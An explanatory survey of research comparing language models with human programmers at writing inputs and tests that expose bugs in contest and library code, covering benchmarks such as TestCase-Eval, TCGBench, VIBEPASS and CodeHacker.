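*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* introduced TestCase-Eval, a benchmark of 500 Codeforces problems from 2024 with 200 wrong submissions for each. For the task of finding one input that makes a given program fail, the researchers chose 20 programs per problem and ranked them by the first official test each one failed. The 40% that failed earliest count as easy, the next 30% as medium and the last 30% as hard.

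Two people with Codeforces ratings of 2080 and 2237 did the same tasks as the models on 20 randomly chosen problems. The table compares their average results with those of four of the 19 models. In the first two columns (Cov@1 and Cov@20), people and models saw only the problem statement, and the score is the share of all wrong programs that their inputs caught. In the other columns, they saw the program they had to break.

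| | One input, code hidden | Twenty inputs, code hidden | All programs, code shown | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 56.2% | 97.2% | 93.3% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 95.7% | 43.8% | 52.7% | 42.5% | 33.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.9% | 82.6% | 41.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.3% | 80.0% | 36.5% | 42.9% | 34.3% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44.4% | 88.4% | 32.3% | 38.8% | 30.4% | 25.5% |

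With the code hidden, the experts were only slightly better than Qwen3-32B. With the code visible, the experts' success rate was 37 percentage points higher, while the model's was 7 points lower. The two tasks used different wrong programs, but this change was much the same for the experts and the model, so the experts evidently benefited far more from seeing the code.

The results by difficulty support the same conclusion. A program that passes many tests usually fails on fewer inputs, so an input that is merely awkward is less likely to break it. Qwen3-32B lost almost 20 points between the easy and the hard programs, while the experts lost 3. The experts' small drop is what one would expect if they had found the mistake and built an input to expose it.

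Two people and 20 problems make a small sample, but the choice of problems can't explain the 50-point gap. Even if all 20 programs for a problem always had the same outcome, leaving only 20 independent results, the margin of error around 93.3% would be about 11 points. The sample is weak evidence about how other people would do, though. Both experts were strong contestants, and an ordinary programmer might do much worse.

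### Slow programs and the rule about small inputs

Qwen3-32B exposed 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers, 38.7% of those that crashed, 22.3% of those that used too much memory, and 21.2% of the slow ones. No model exposed more than 27.7% of the slow programs.

The researchers don't break down the experts' score by kind of failure, but we can estimate its limits. Each model's overall score is an average over the four kinds of failure, and the published figures are consistent if about 73% of the programs gave wrong answers and about 24% were too slow. The experts missed 6.7% of the programs. Even if all of those were slow programs, the experts found failing tests for roughly 70% of the slow ones, assuming that their 20 problems had a similar mix.

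That would be surprising if the experts had to type out a small input, as the models did. The experts probably wrote code to generate large ones, but the paper doesn't describe their tools or how long they had.

However, the rule can't explain the whole gap. Even if all the programs the experts failed to break were ones that gave wrong answers, the experts still broke about 91% of the wrong-answer programs, 39 percentage points more than Qwen3-32B. Some of those programs may also need large inputs to fail, but probably not enough of them to explain that difference.

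### Reasoning before the answer

Prompting the model to think step by step exposed significantly more faults than asking only for the input, especially faults that only an unusual edge case reveals. The researchers show the difference in a chart but don't give the numbers. All the model scores above come from the step-by-step prompt.

R1-Distill-Qwen-32B exposed 41.6% of the faults, compared with 32.3% for Qwen2.5-32B. The two share a base model, but DeepSeek trained the former to reason at length, using chains of thought written by R1. Most of the gain came from programs that gave wrong answers, where the scores were 48.0% and 36.8%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B could also write up to 18,000 tokens per answer, while most models were limited to 2,048, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the training and how much from the higher limit.

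The order of the two models reversed when the code was hidden: with one input, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B caught 31.9% of the wrong programs and Qwen2.5-32B caught 44.4%. The researchers conclude that reasoning models do better at both tasks, but with the code hidden this is true mainly of the Qwen3 models. Long reasoning seems to help a model more with finding the mistake in a particular program than with thinking of generally awkward inputs.

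### Six volunteers with 15 minutes per program

Cao and colleagues used more people, and let the models write input generators. Their benchmark, TCGBench, has 208 problems, of which 129 come from NOIP, a Chinese programming contest for school students, and 79 are textbook exercises in implementing a standard algorithm. Each problem comes with five wrong programs that pass at least 60% of the official tests. (*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) describes a different benchmark with the same name, built from 1,840 problems on AtCoder, Codeforces and Nowcoder. Scores on the two are not comparable.)

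The prompt contains one worked example and asks the model to explain the program's mistake and how to exploit it, then write a test generator in Python. If a problem allows many separate test cases in one input, the generator must print only one, so that a model can't succeed by printing thousands and getting lucky.

The six volunteers were undergraduates with at least three years of competitive programming experience. Each worked on 50 to 80 wrong programs and had 15 minutes for each. The table shows some results from the June 2025 version of the paper, with success@1 and success@10 labeled "one try" and "ten tries".

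| | NOIP, one try | NOIP, ten tries | Exercises, one try | Exercises, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 90.1% | not measured | 82.1% | not measured |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.7% | 80.0% | 44.1% | 71.0% |
| o3-mini | 62.7% | 83.9% | 49.2% | 68.2% |
| o1-mini | 56.4% | 83.1% | 45.5% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 91.6% | 42.1% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4 | 44.4% | 86.4% | 41.5% | 77.3% |

With one try, the best models trailed the volunteers by 23 points on the NOIP problems and 33 on the exercises. They came much closer on a separate task, writing a generator that only had to print valid inputs. The volunteers scored 96.1% and 95.1% on that task, and OpenAI's o1 scored 88.5% and 89.2%. As on TestCase-Eval, the models fell far behind only when they had to target a particular mistake.

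The volunteers may have had more than one try, since fifteen minutes is long enough to write a generator, run it, see that it doesn't work and write another. Cao and colleagues recorded a failure if a volunteer didn't produce a successful generator in time, but they don't explain whether volunteers could run the programs or learn the result before the time ran out. If they could, the columns for ten tries may be the fairer comparison. In those, GPT-4o is slightly ahead of the volunteers on the NOIP problems and GPT-4 is 5 points behind them on the exercises. But the time limit may also have held the volunteers back, since with another half an hour they might have written successful generators for some of the programs they missed.

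Extra tries helped some models much more than others. R1 was 14 points ahead of GPT-4o on the NOIP problems with one try but 12 points behind with ten, because R1 mostly succeeded on the same programs each time.

TCGBench is also relevant to Sinha and colleagues' argument, based on estimated solving rates, that breaking a program is harder than solving the problem. Cao and colleagues kept only problems that o1-mini had solved in full at its first attempt, to make sure that models could understand them. Yet o1-mini broke only about 52% of the wrong programs for those problems with one try. So a model can fail to break a program even when it has written a correct solution to the same problem. The 52% is not quite comparable with a solving rate of 100%, because o1-mini might fail some of the problems on a second attempt. It may also have memorized published solutions, since the NOIP problems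 date from 1998 to 2022.

### Giving the model an expert's note about the bug

Cao and colleagues wrote notes on 66 of the wrong NOIP programs, explaining the mistake in each and describing, step by step, how to build an input that exposes it. They also wrote a working generator for each program.

One of these programs counts the dates in a given period that read the same backwards when written as eight digits, such as 20100102. The program gives February 28 days in every year. The note points this out and advises finding a 29 February that reads the same backwards and using it as both the start and the end of the period. The only such date is 29 February 9220, written 92200229. For that one-day period, the right answer is 1, but the program prints 0.

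With the note in the prompt, models did far better:

| Model | All NOIP programs, no note, one try | The 66 programs, with notes, one try | The 66 programs, with notes, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 62.7% | 83.2% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.7% | 77.9% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.3% | 58.3% | 81.7% |

The columns cover different sets of programs, so the differences between them only roughly indicate how much the notes helped. Cao and colleagues also compared three models with and without notes on the same 66 programs, and all three did significantly better with notes when given one try.

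The notes contain more than a diagnosis, so they do not establish that diagnosis is the models' weakness. For example, someone who follows the advice about 29 February has little left to do except reverse the digits 0229 to get the year. A fairer test of diagnosis would supply the explanation of the mistake without the instructions.

Another note suggests that the instructions matter a good deal. The buggy program converts numbers to a negative base and should print digits above nine as letters, but it prints "A" as 65, the letter's character code. Without the note, a model tried converting −1 to base −2, which never needs a letter. The note describes the program's output in a muddled way, but it correctly recommends a base below −10 and a number whose conversion contains a letter. A model given the note wrote a generator that worked.

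Even with such detailed help, o3-mini's first try failed on about one program in six. In those cases it couldn't reliably turn a description of the right input into the input itself.

Cao and colleagues also used the notes to fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, and tested it on the textbook exercises without notes. With one try, its success rate rose from 28.3% to 40.2%, about the same as GPT-4o-mini's. With ten tries, it rose from 56.7% to 91.7%, the highest of any model in the study. Part of this improvement is a matter of format, since before fine-tuning the model often produced repetitive nonsense and no usable generator.

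The trained model tended to report common mistakes, such as integer overflow, even in programs that guarded against them. This may be why it did so well with ten tries, since naming a different common mistake each time will eventually give the right answer for many programs. This tendency makes the model less useful to a programmer who wants one reliable diagnosis.

### Later comparisons

All the models in these two studies date from before mid-2025, so their scores don't show how models compare with people today. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models were not good enough in 2025 to enter the competition's algorithmic division. But that competition tests writing programs, and the evidence on finding test cases that break them is less direct.

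Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Problem Solving*, collected 1,046 programs from the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese site whose users can break, or "hack", a solution long after it has passed every official test. These are apparently the same hacked programs that Deng and colleagues later used. Each program had already been hacked by someone, so people score 100% by construction. That score can't be compared with results from two experts or under a 15-minute limit, because it reflects years of effort by a whole community whose members also chose which programs to attack.

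With a zero-shot prompt and one try, Gemini 3 Pro Preview broke 44.2% of the programs, GPT-5 broke 38.2% and Claude Opus 4.5 broke 9.0%, far below the two-thirds that the later Claude Opus 4.8 broke in the tests by Deng and colleagues. Allowing many tries made a large difference here too, with Gemini breaking 93 of a sample of 100 programs when given up to 100 tries on each. Slow programs were still harder to break than those with ordinary logical errors, even though these models could write generators. The rule about small inputs was therefore probably not the only reason for the low scores on slow programs in TestCase-Eval.

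Xu and colleagues also had the models try to solve the problems, which allows a direct test of the claim about solving and breaking. Gemini broke 59.7% of the programs whose problems it had solved and 29.7% of the rest, so solving a problem clearly helped but did not guarantee breaking the program. Together with the overall rate of 44.2%, these figures imply that Gemini had solved the problems behind about 48% of the programs. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B implies that it had solved the problems behind 19% of the programs, and it broke 20%. For these models, breaking a program that had passed every official test was about as hard as solving its problem, which is very different from the pattern that Sinha and colleagues reported for o3-mini and R1.

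The models also found faults that the site's tests and users had left in place. Xu and colleagues took 5,060 accepted programs with no known failing test case, favoring problems where people's hacks had often succeeded. With repeated tries, GPT-OSS-120B broke over 10% of them, and the site's system checked each success against the official solution. This doesn't show that the model was better than a human expert who tried, because nobody knows how many of these programs a person had ever examined.

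Comparisons between models and people depend as much on how the people were chosen as on how the models were. *Decoding Logic Errors* (2023) found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were both much better than students at identifying bugs in faulty code. In *DePro* (2026), ChatGPT-5 generally needed fewer attempts to repair a wrong contest program than the person who had written it, but the researchers had picked people who had repeatedly submitted wrong answers. Neither study had models or people produce failing test cases.

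The experts and volunteers in the 2025 studies also had an advantage over contestants because they knew that every program they were given was wrong. The Codeforces user kostka published hacking statistics for one 2014 round in the site's lower division. Of 129 attempts, 9 succeeded, and many of the rest used invalid inputs. On the easiest problem, 18 of the 2,211 solutions that reached the final tests were wrong, and none of the 49 hacking attempts succeeded.

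## Telling the model, or not telling it, that the program is wrong

In most of the experiments so far, the prompt told the model that the program had a bug, but a programmer checking new code doesn't know whether it has one. VIBEPASS, the benchmark by Bansal and colleagues, measures the effect of this information by presenting the same programs under two conditions. In one, the prompt tells the model that the program has a bug and asks for a test that exposes it. In the other, the model first judges whether the program is correct and writes a test only if it decides the program is buggy.

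### The programs

The benchmark has 173 buggy programs for 76 problems from LeetCode and AtCoder, two programming sites. Bansal and colleagues began with 1,055 problems published between May 2023 and April 2025 and kept hard ones, which at least two of three earlier models had failed to solve. They then had a range of models, mostly from 2025, write solutions. Each buggy program they kept passes 10% to 90% of its problem's official tests and fails by giving a wrong answer. When several programs qualified, they preferred those that passed more tests and failed in different ways. The most common faults are a missed edge case (32%), an incorrect condition (28%) and an off-by-one error (27%). Only 8% of the programs use the wrong algorithm.

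These programs are much easier to break than REFUTE's. On average, they pass 61% of the official tests, so a randomly chosen official test would expose one 39% of the time. This is a demanding baseline because the official tests are meant to catch mistakes, but a model that reads the code ought to beat it.

### What the warning is worth

The table gives results for twelve models from 2025 and early 2026. "Solved" is the share of the 76 problems for which the model wrote a correct program itself. "Complete test" is short for complete separating test.

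| Model | Solved | Valid input, with warning | Complete test, with warning | Called the program buggy, no warning | Complete test, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7% | 84.4% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 71.1% | 90.2% | 72.3% | 85.0% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.9% | 80.4% | 70.5% | 78.6% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.6% | 94.8% | 69.4% | 83.2% | 59.5% |
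| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1% | 89.0% | 68.8% | 80.4% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.1% | 88.4% | 68.2% | 83.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.1% | 76.3% | 65.3% | 74.0% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.9% | 95.4% | 63.0% | 75.1% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.4% | 89.0% | 60.7% | 62.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 48.7% | 92.5% | 52.0% | 54.9% | 17.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 46.0% | 66.5% | 39.3% | 57.2% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 89.6% | 26.0% | 39.9% | 15.6% |
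| Mean | 63.1% | 86.4% | 61.3% | 71.4% | 49.9% |

When warned that the program was wrong, the models wrote a complete separating test for 61.3% of the programs on average, ranging from 26.0% to 79.8%. Without the warning, the average fell to 49.9%. Even with the warning, only 31.8% of Flash-Lite's inputs separated the two programs, a lower rate than the random official test achieved.

Bansal and colleagues also compared the two conditions program by program. With the warning, the models wrote a complete test for 71.2% of the programs they had called buggy without it, and for 33.6% of those they had accepted as correct. The wrongly accepted programs account for about 9 of the 11 points lost without the warning. The warning doesn't identify the fault, so the models could evidently find many faults they had missed, once they were told that the program was wrong.

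The warning helped the strongest models least. Without it, Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on one fewer program and GPT-OSS-120B on one more, while GPT-5 nano's score fell by 34 points. A little under half of nano's drop came from wrong verdicts, and the rest from worse tests. It wrote a complete test for 32.6% of the programs it correctly called buggy, compared with 66.3% of the same programs when it had the warning. Having to judge the program seems to have made this small model worse at writing the test. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of a few points for a single model may be due to chance.

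### Whether the main difficulty is guessing the mistake

Bansal and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly with guessing what is wrong with the program, and much less with predicting the correct output. With the warning, 86.4% of answers had a valid input, but only 63.8% had a separating one, a gap of about 23 points. The gap between answers with a valid input and answers that also had the correct output was about 8 points. When a model found a separating input, it also gave the correct output 96% of the time. For example, anyone who thinks of trying "-3 -1" on the largest-sum program can easily see that the answer should be −1.

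However, the models chose their own inputs. A model that can't work out the answer for a complicated input can submit a simpler one that the buggy program handles correctly. This would be scored as a failure to separate the programs, even though the model's difficulty was predicting the output. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* removed this choice in one experiment by giving models inputs already known to trigger the faults, along with a description of the intended behaviour. The resulting tests still detected at most about 30% of the faults. The faults were especially hard and most of the models were smaller, so this figure isn't comparable with 96%, but predicting the output is clearly not always easy.

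The larger gap also includes two kinds of failure. A model may misunderstand the fault, or it may understand the fault but fail to build an input that reaches it. Even with Cao and colleagues' expert notes, which described both the mistake and how to expose it, o3-mini failed on one program in six at its first try.

The balance also changes when models are not told that the program is wrong. Among the programs that models correctly called buggy, the gap was about 12 points for finding a separating input and about 11 for predicting the output. Nemotron 3 Nano, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for well over half of the output gap. The conclusion is better supported for the other models.

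### Coding ability and finding failing test cases

The paper's table suggests that its claim that the ability to expose faults "does not scale with general coding ability" is too strong. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the share of problems solved and the share of programs for which the model wrote a complete test (with the warning) is 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation and 0 none. Without Flash-Lite, which is last on both measures, the correlation is 0.64. Both figures are imprecise because there are so few models. The 95% intervals run from about 0.4 to 0.9 for all twelve and from about 0.1 to 0.9 without Flash-Lite, but the best estimate is still a substantial relation.

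The data fit the narrower claim that models weak at coding are also poor at finding failing test cases. Beyond a certain level, better coding scores don't predict better results. Among the eight models that solved more than half of the problems, the correlation between problems solved and faults exposed is about −0.1. Sonnet 4.6 exposed slightly more faults than Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it solved only 57.9% of the problems and Gemini solved 92.1%.

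Even that may partly reflect how Bansal and colleagues measured coding ability. A score based on 76 problems has a margin of error of about 10 points, which tends to hide a relation among models with similar scores. The models may also have seen solutions to some of these problems in training, which would raise their coding scores but help less with buggy programs that other models had newly written.

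### Judging programs that may be correct

All 173 programs in VIBEPASS are buggy, so it can't measure false alarms. A prompt that made models more likely to call a program buggy would improve the score even if it didn't make their verdicts more reliable.

Small changes in a prompt can have this effect. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) found that models asked to explain and fix a program tended to assume it had a defect, even when it met every requirement. The researchers reduced this tendency by having the model first list what the program should do and then check each item. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), GPT-4o rejected more correct programs as the prompts became more complex. Prompts can also make models approve faulty code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found that stressing the benefits of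 approval, such as keeping work moving, made models miss even obvious security flaws, which they caught about 91% of the time with neutral wording.

Deng and colleagues built USACO-Judge to measure both kinds of error. It contains 900 programs written by people and models for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. A third of the programs are correct, so a model that always answers "wrong" scores about 67%. On the harder problems, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored slightly below that, at 64.6% without tools and 65.3% when it could run code. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 82.4% without tools, and Arbiter scored 84.5%.

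Their results also show that a collection of only buggy programs can be misleading. The table compares verdicts on USACO-Judge with verdicts on the hacked programs from the Universal Online Judge, all of which are buggy.

| Model | Right verdicts, hacked programs | Hacked programs broken | Right verdicts, USACO-Judge, easier | Right verdicts, USACO-Judge, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, no tools | 87.6% | 10.9% | 66.4% | 64.6% |
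| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, running code | 67.4% | 31.5% | 85.6% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no tools | 73.1% | 22.0% | 74.9% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running code | 63.2% | 49.4% | 96.3% | 77.6% |

Without tools, Qwen called 87.6% of the hacked programs wrong but could break only 10.9% of them, so it had no working test for most of its correct verdicts. When the models could run code, both broke more than twice as many hacked programs but became worse at judging them. Models probably become more willing to accept a program after testing it and finding no failure. This willingness helped on the mixed collection, because some of those programs were correct.

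A developer can shift the trade-off between the two errors but not remove it. In one training run, Deng and colleagues added a penalty for accepting a wrong program. On the harder problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that the model accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. The researchers left the penalty out of the final model.

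### Using the test to repair the program

Bansal and colleagues next asked whether a test helps a model repair a program. They always told the model that the program was buggy, and they counted a repair as successful only if the new program passed every official test. In the three conditions, the model received no test, wrote its own test before making the repair, or received a test that, according to their summary of the work, the same model had written in the earlier experiment. Tests of either kind could be wrong, and a little over half of each kind were complete separating tests.

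| Condition | Repaired, all programs | Repaired, where both tests exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 47.6% | 63.9% |
| The model's own test | 41.6% | 64.2% |
| A supplied test | 45.9% | 57.8% |

The figures for all programs are averages over eleven models, excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all the underlying percentages are multiples of 0.5, as expected with 200 programs but not with 173, so the repair experiment may have used a different version of the benchmark.

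Writing a test first lowered the success rate by 6 points on average. The three Gemini models each lost between 13 and 15 points, while the other eight lost about 3 on average, though one of them, GPT-5 mini, gained 2.5. Supplying tests lowered the average by 1.7 points, which is small enough to be chance given how much the models differed.

The right-hand column covers only programs for which both tests exposed the fault, between 32 and 115 per model. Success was 6.4 points higher with the model's own test than with the supplied one, a statistically significant difference. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a test is more useful to a model when it comes from the same line of reasoning as the repair. The results for strong models fit this explanation best. GPT-5.2 Codex did 16.9 points better with its own test, while Flash-Lite did 28.1 points worse.

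Compared with using no test, a test the model wrote itself improved the success rate by only 0.3 points, even when it exposed the fault. A supplied test that exposed the fault lowered the rate by 6.1 points. The model may have changed the program to handle the supplied example without fixing the general mistake, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Bansal and colleagues blame the overall losses on tests that missed the fault and misled the model. A rough calculation supports this for the models' own tests. If the median of 89 programs in the right-hand column applied to every model, success on the remaining programs must have fallen by about 11 points. For supplied tests, the same calculation gives a small gain on the remaining programs, so bad tests don't seem to explain that loss. Supplying the test together with the reasoning that produced it would help, since the own-test condition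 gives the model both.

Tests were much more useful in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) than in VIBEPASS. Haeri and Ghelichi had one model write a short Python function from a brief request and another write tests without seeing the code. Software then ran the tests and reported the failures for repair. VIBEPASS treats repair as a reasoning task, so its models had to work out for themselves what a test revealed.

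Haeri and Ghelichi compared two prompts for the test writer. One contained only the request and an instruction to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. The other added a specification, split into separate rules, and asked for one test per rule. Both test writers produced the same number of tests. With the specification, the repaired code was correct 38 percentage points more often, whether Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 had written the original. Tests written without the specification also rejected 33% of functions that were already correct, while those based on it rejected none. These false alarms can make the code worse. For example, if the test writer wrongly expects one hour to appear as "1h 0m 0s", the repaired code could end up printing that instead of the correct "1h".

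The content of the specification mattered more than its layout. A test writer given the specification as a plain paragraph caught 27 of 30 bugs, and one given it as a list of rules caught all 30. A test writer that had to plan the tests without it caught 2. But the requests omitted, by design, rules that the final tests checked, so a test writer without the specification often could not determine the right answer. On eight tasks whose difficulty lay in the algorithm, the specification made no difference. Contest problems already state their rules in full, so the 38-point gain applies mainly to vague requests.

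In another experiment, Deng and colleagues used Arbiter to guide GPT-OSS-120B through the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. When Arbiter rejected a program, GPT-OSS-120B used its diagnosis to revise the code. With at most 50 official submissions per problem, the expected score was 385.5 points, above the threshold for a gold medal. With feedback from the official judge instead, the expected score was 334.6, below the threshold. The diagnoses can't explain the whole gain, because Arbiter also let the model discard bad programs without using up submissions. Even unreliable tests may help such a system. *REAgent* (2026), which repairs reported faults in existing software, produced correct tests less than half of the time, but its developers still credit the tests with improving the repairs.

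### How buggy code misleads the test writer

Many test-writing tools assume that the program is right and keep only the tests it passes. Mathews and Nagappan (2024), in *Design choices made by LLM-based test generators prevent them from finding bugs*, ran three test-writing tools on 287 buggy programs by first-year students. Two of them, CoverAgent and CoverUp, used GPT-4o and filtered or rewrote tests that failed. The third, GitHub Copilot, kept every test it wrote.

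For 194 of the 287 programs (67.6%), Copilot's tests failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference solution. CoverAgent and CoverUp also generated tests like these but discarded 470 and 400 of them, respectively. CoverAgent also told the model to avoid writing more tests like the ones that had failed. Of the test suites CoverAgent kept, 59.6% passed on the buggy program and failed on the reference solution, as did 68.1% of CoverUp's. With such a suite, fixing the bug makes a test fail. These tools are now old, but a better model wouldn't solve the problem as long as the filter rejects every test that exposes a fault.

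*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* reports a 2026 experiment that found the same pattern on a larger scale. The researchers planted small faults in 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python projects. A model wrote tests for each changed version and revised them for up to six rounds, until they passed on the faulty code. Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the tests protected the planted fault, while 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it. Most of the protective tests still protected the fault several changes later.

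The buggy code itself also influences what the model writes, so removing the filter isn't enough. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) measured this by running every test on both the buggy and repaired versions of 318 Java methods with real bugs. They call a test misguided if it passes on the buggy version and fails on the repaired one, the reverse of a fail-to-pass test. For example, one method should treat two pieces of text as equal if their characters match, but the buggy version returns "false" when Java stores them as different types of object. Shown this code, a model wrote a test that required the method to return "false".

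Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. When the prompt contained the buggy method, the models wrote an average of 138 misguided tests and 104 fail-to-pass tests. When it contained the repaired method, they averaged 16 misguided and 304 fail-to-pass tests. Reasoning models wrote more misguided tests than the others. The researchers also measured the average log probability that three models assigned to the tokens of existing tests. Misguided tests scored higher when the prompt contained the buggy code, and fail-to-pass tests scored higher when it contained the repaired code.

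A programmer doesn't have the repaired version, so Zhao and colleagues tried replacing the buggy code with a description. The model reads the method, describes what it is meant to do, then writes tests from the description without seeing the code. Li and colleagues used a similar step in Differential Prompting. In a stronger version, the model first looks for mistakes and omissions, then describes how the method should behave. The table gives averages per model.

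| What the prompt for writing tests contained | Misguided tests | Fail-to-pass tests | Methods with a fail-to-pass test (of 318) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 138 | 104 | 45 |
| Buggy code and an instruction to look for bugs first | 174 | 138 | 54 |
| Buggy code and a description | 146 | 122 | 52 |
| Neither code nor description | 64 | 95 | 55 |
| Description only | 113 | 187 | 73 |
| Description written after looking for bugs | 87 | 230 | 87 |

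Models that saw only the method's name and surroundings, without its code or a description, exposed bugs in more methods than models that saw the buggy code. Asking the model to look for bugs while the code remained in the prompt produced more fail-to-pass tests, but also more misguided ones. Of these prompts, this one is closest to VIBEPASS's warning, though the model isn't told that there is a bug. Having the model look for bugs first and then removing the code worked best, but exposed the bug in only 27% of the methods.

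Two people checked the 318 descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote with the stronger prompt. They found that 198 described the correct behaviour, 48 preserved the bug, and 72 did neither. The tests exposed the bug for 40% of the methods with a correct description and 13% of those whose description preserved it. A correct description therefore helped a great deal, but most still did not lead to a test that exposed the bug. The stronger prompt also raised the share of tests that failed on both versions, from about 16% with the buggy code to 18%, because models sometimes invented requirements.

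Including faulty code in the prompt makes a model's tests less effective even when the prompt also has a proper specification. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write tests for faulty Python programs. Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults. Adding the faulty code to the description lowered detection for every model, by 9 to 18 percentage points. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its own tests didn't restore the detection rate. When the model wrote its tests in the same conversation as the faulty program, as coding assistants often do, the tests detected about 14% of the faults.

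The tests written from the description alone often triggered the fewest faults, even though they detected the most. Seeing the code often helped the models trigger the fault but made them worse at stating the correct output. This matters when comparing studies of failing test cases, because a wrong expected output doesn't directly lower a model's score on REFUTE but invalidates its test on VIBEPASS. A programmer without a reference solution could let the model read the code to choose an input, then ask for the correct output in a new conversation that contains only the problem statement and that input.

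A model may not need to see the buggy program if it has a reference solution and can write many inputs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents, including ones running on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, a problem statement and one correct solution. Each agent wrote up to 50 inputs per problem without seeing the programs to be tested. On 26,682 submissions that AtCoder had rejected, the agents' inputs caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, while the official tests caught 93.6%. Randomly generated inputs caught about 83%, so most of these programs were easy to break. But the GPT-5.4 agent's inputs also exposed 589 buggy programs among 20,375 that AtCoder had accepted.

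## An agent tested by removing its parts

When an agent can run code, generate inputs in several ways and retry after a failure, its score doesn't show which of these abilities matter. Researchers can find out with an ablation, removing one part at a time and measuring how far the score falls. *CodeHacker*, first posted in February 2026 and presented that July at ACL, a conference on computational linguistics, describes an agent with more parts than REFUTE's. Removing each of four parts lowered the score by between 0.4 and 4.8 percentage points, while switching off a model's reasoning lowered the score by as much as 41 points.

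### The programs it attacks

The targets are C++ programs that pass the tests in CodeContests+ but fail the official tests for the same problem. The researchers found about 6,000 of them. They are harder to break than ordinary wrong submissions because they have already passed one set of tests. They are probably easier to break than the hacked programs from the Universal Online Judge, which had passed the official tests.

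The agent supplies only an input. An attack succeeds if the input is valid, the reference solution handles it correctly, and the target prints a wrong answer, crashes, or exceeds the time or memory limit. Because the time and memory limits affect the result, the researchers copied the Windows compilers and settings that Codeforces uses. Expert programmers checked a random sample of 600 generated inputs and found that all were valid and made their targets fail, so the true error rate is very likely below 0.5%.

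### Repairing the validator and the checker

The agent attacks its own validator before it attacks any program. A model writes the validator from the problem's limits, then reads the validator's code and proposes two inputs, an invalid one that the validator might accept and a valid one that it might reject. If the validator misjudges either input, the model gets both inputs and writes a new validator. The loop stops after a set number of attacks in a row fail.

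CodeContests+ contained both kinds of mistake. One problem allows memory blocks whose sizes are powers of two, with exponents from 0 to 29, but its validator required an exponent of at least 1, so no test could include a block of size 1. Another problem describes a network of up to 2,000 people and 100,000 friendships, but its validator allowed a friendship between every pair, or nearly 2 million. A correct program designed for 100,000 friendships could exceed the time limit on such an input.

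The checker, which decides whether an output is acceptable when several are right, goes through a similar loop. The model looks for a wrong output that the checker accepts or an unusual correct one that it rejects. If the model is mistaken about which outputs are correct, its repair can break a working checker. The model therefore uses only tiny inputs and writes out how it got the answer, and a second model reviews the result. The validator loop has no second model, although misreading a limit could also break a working validator. The researchers reviewed every changed validator and checker by hand, and experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases.

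*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) selects a validator instead of repairing one. A model writes 10 valid and 30 nearly valid inputs, then three validators, and the system keeps the validator that classifies the most inputs correctly. The chosen validator can't be better than the best of the three, but one mislabelled input does less harm than it would in a repair loop.

The table shows how each of CodeHacker's steps changed the verdicts on 1,000 problems that need a special checker.

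| Tests and tools | Wrong programs rejected | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original CodeContests+ | 82.18% | 95.34% |
| With the repaired validator | 82.08% | 95.50% |
| With the repaired checker too | 84.04% | 96.62% |
| With inputs from the attacks too | 96.05% | 96.38% |

The repaired validator let a few more wrong programs through because only invalid inputs had caught them. For example, a largest-sum program might wrongly start `best` at 0 and have room for only 100 numbers, which is all the problem requires. An invalid test with 150 numbers crashes it, but without that test it may pass. The same test would crash a correct program with room for 100 numbers, so the repair also raised the share of correct programs accepted.

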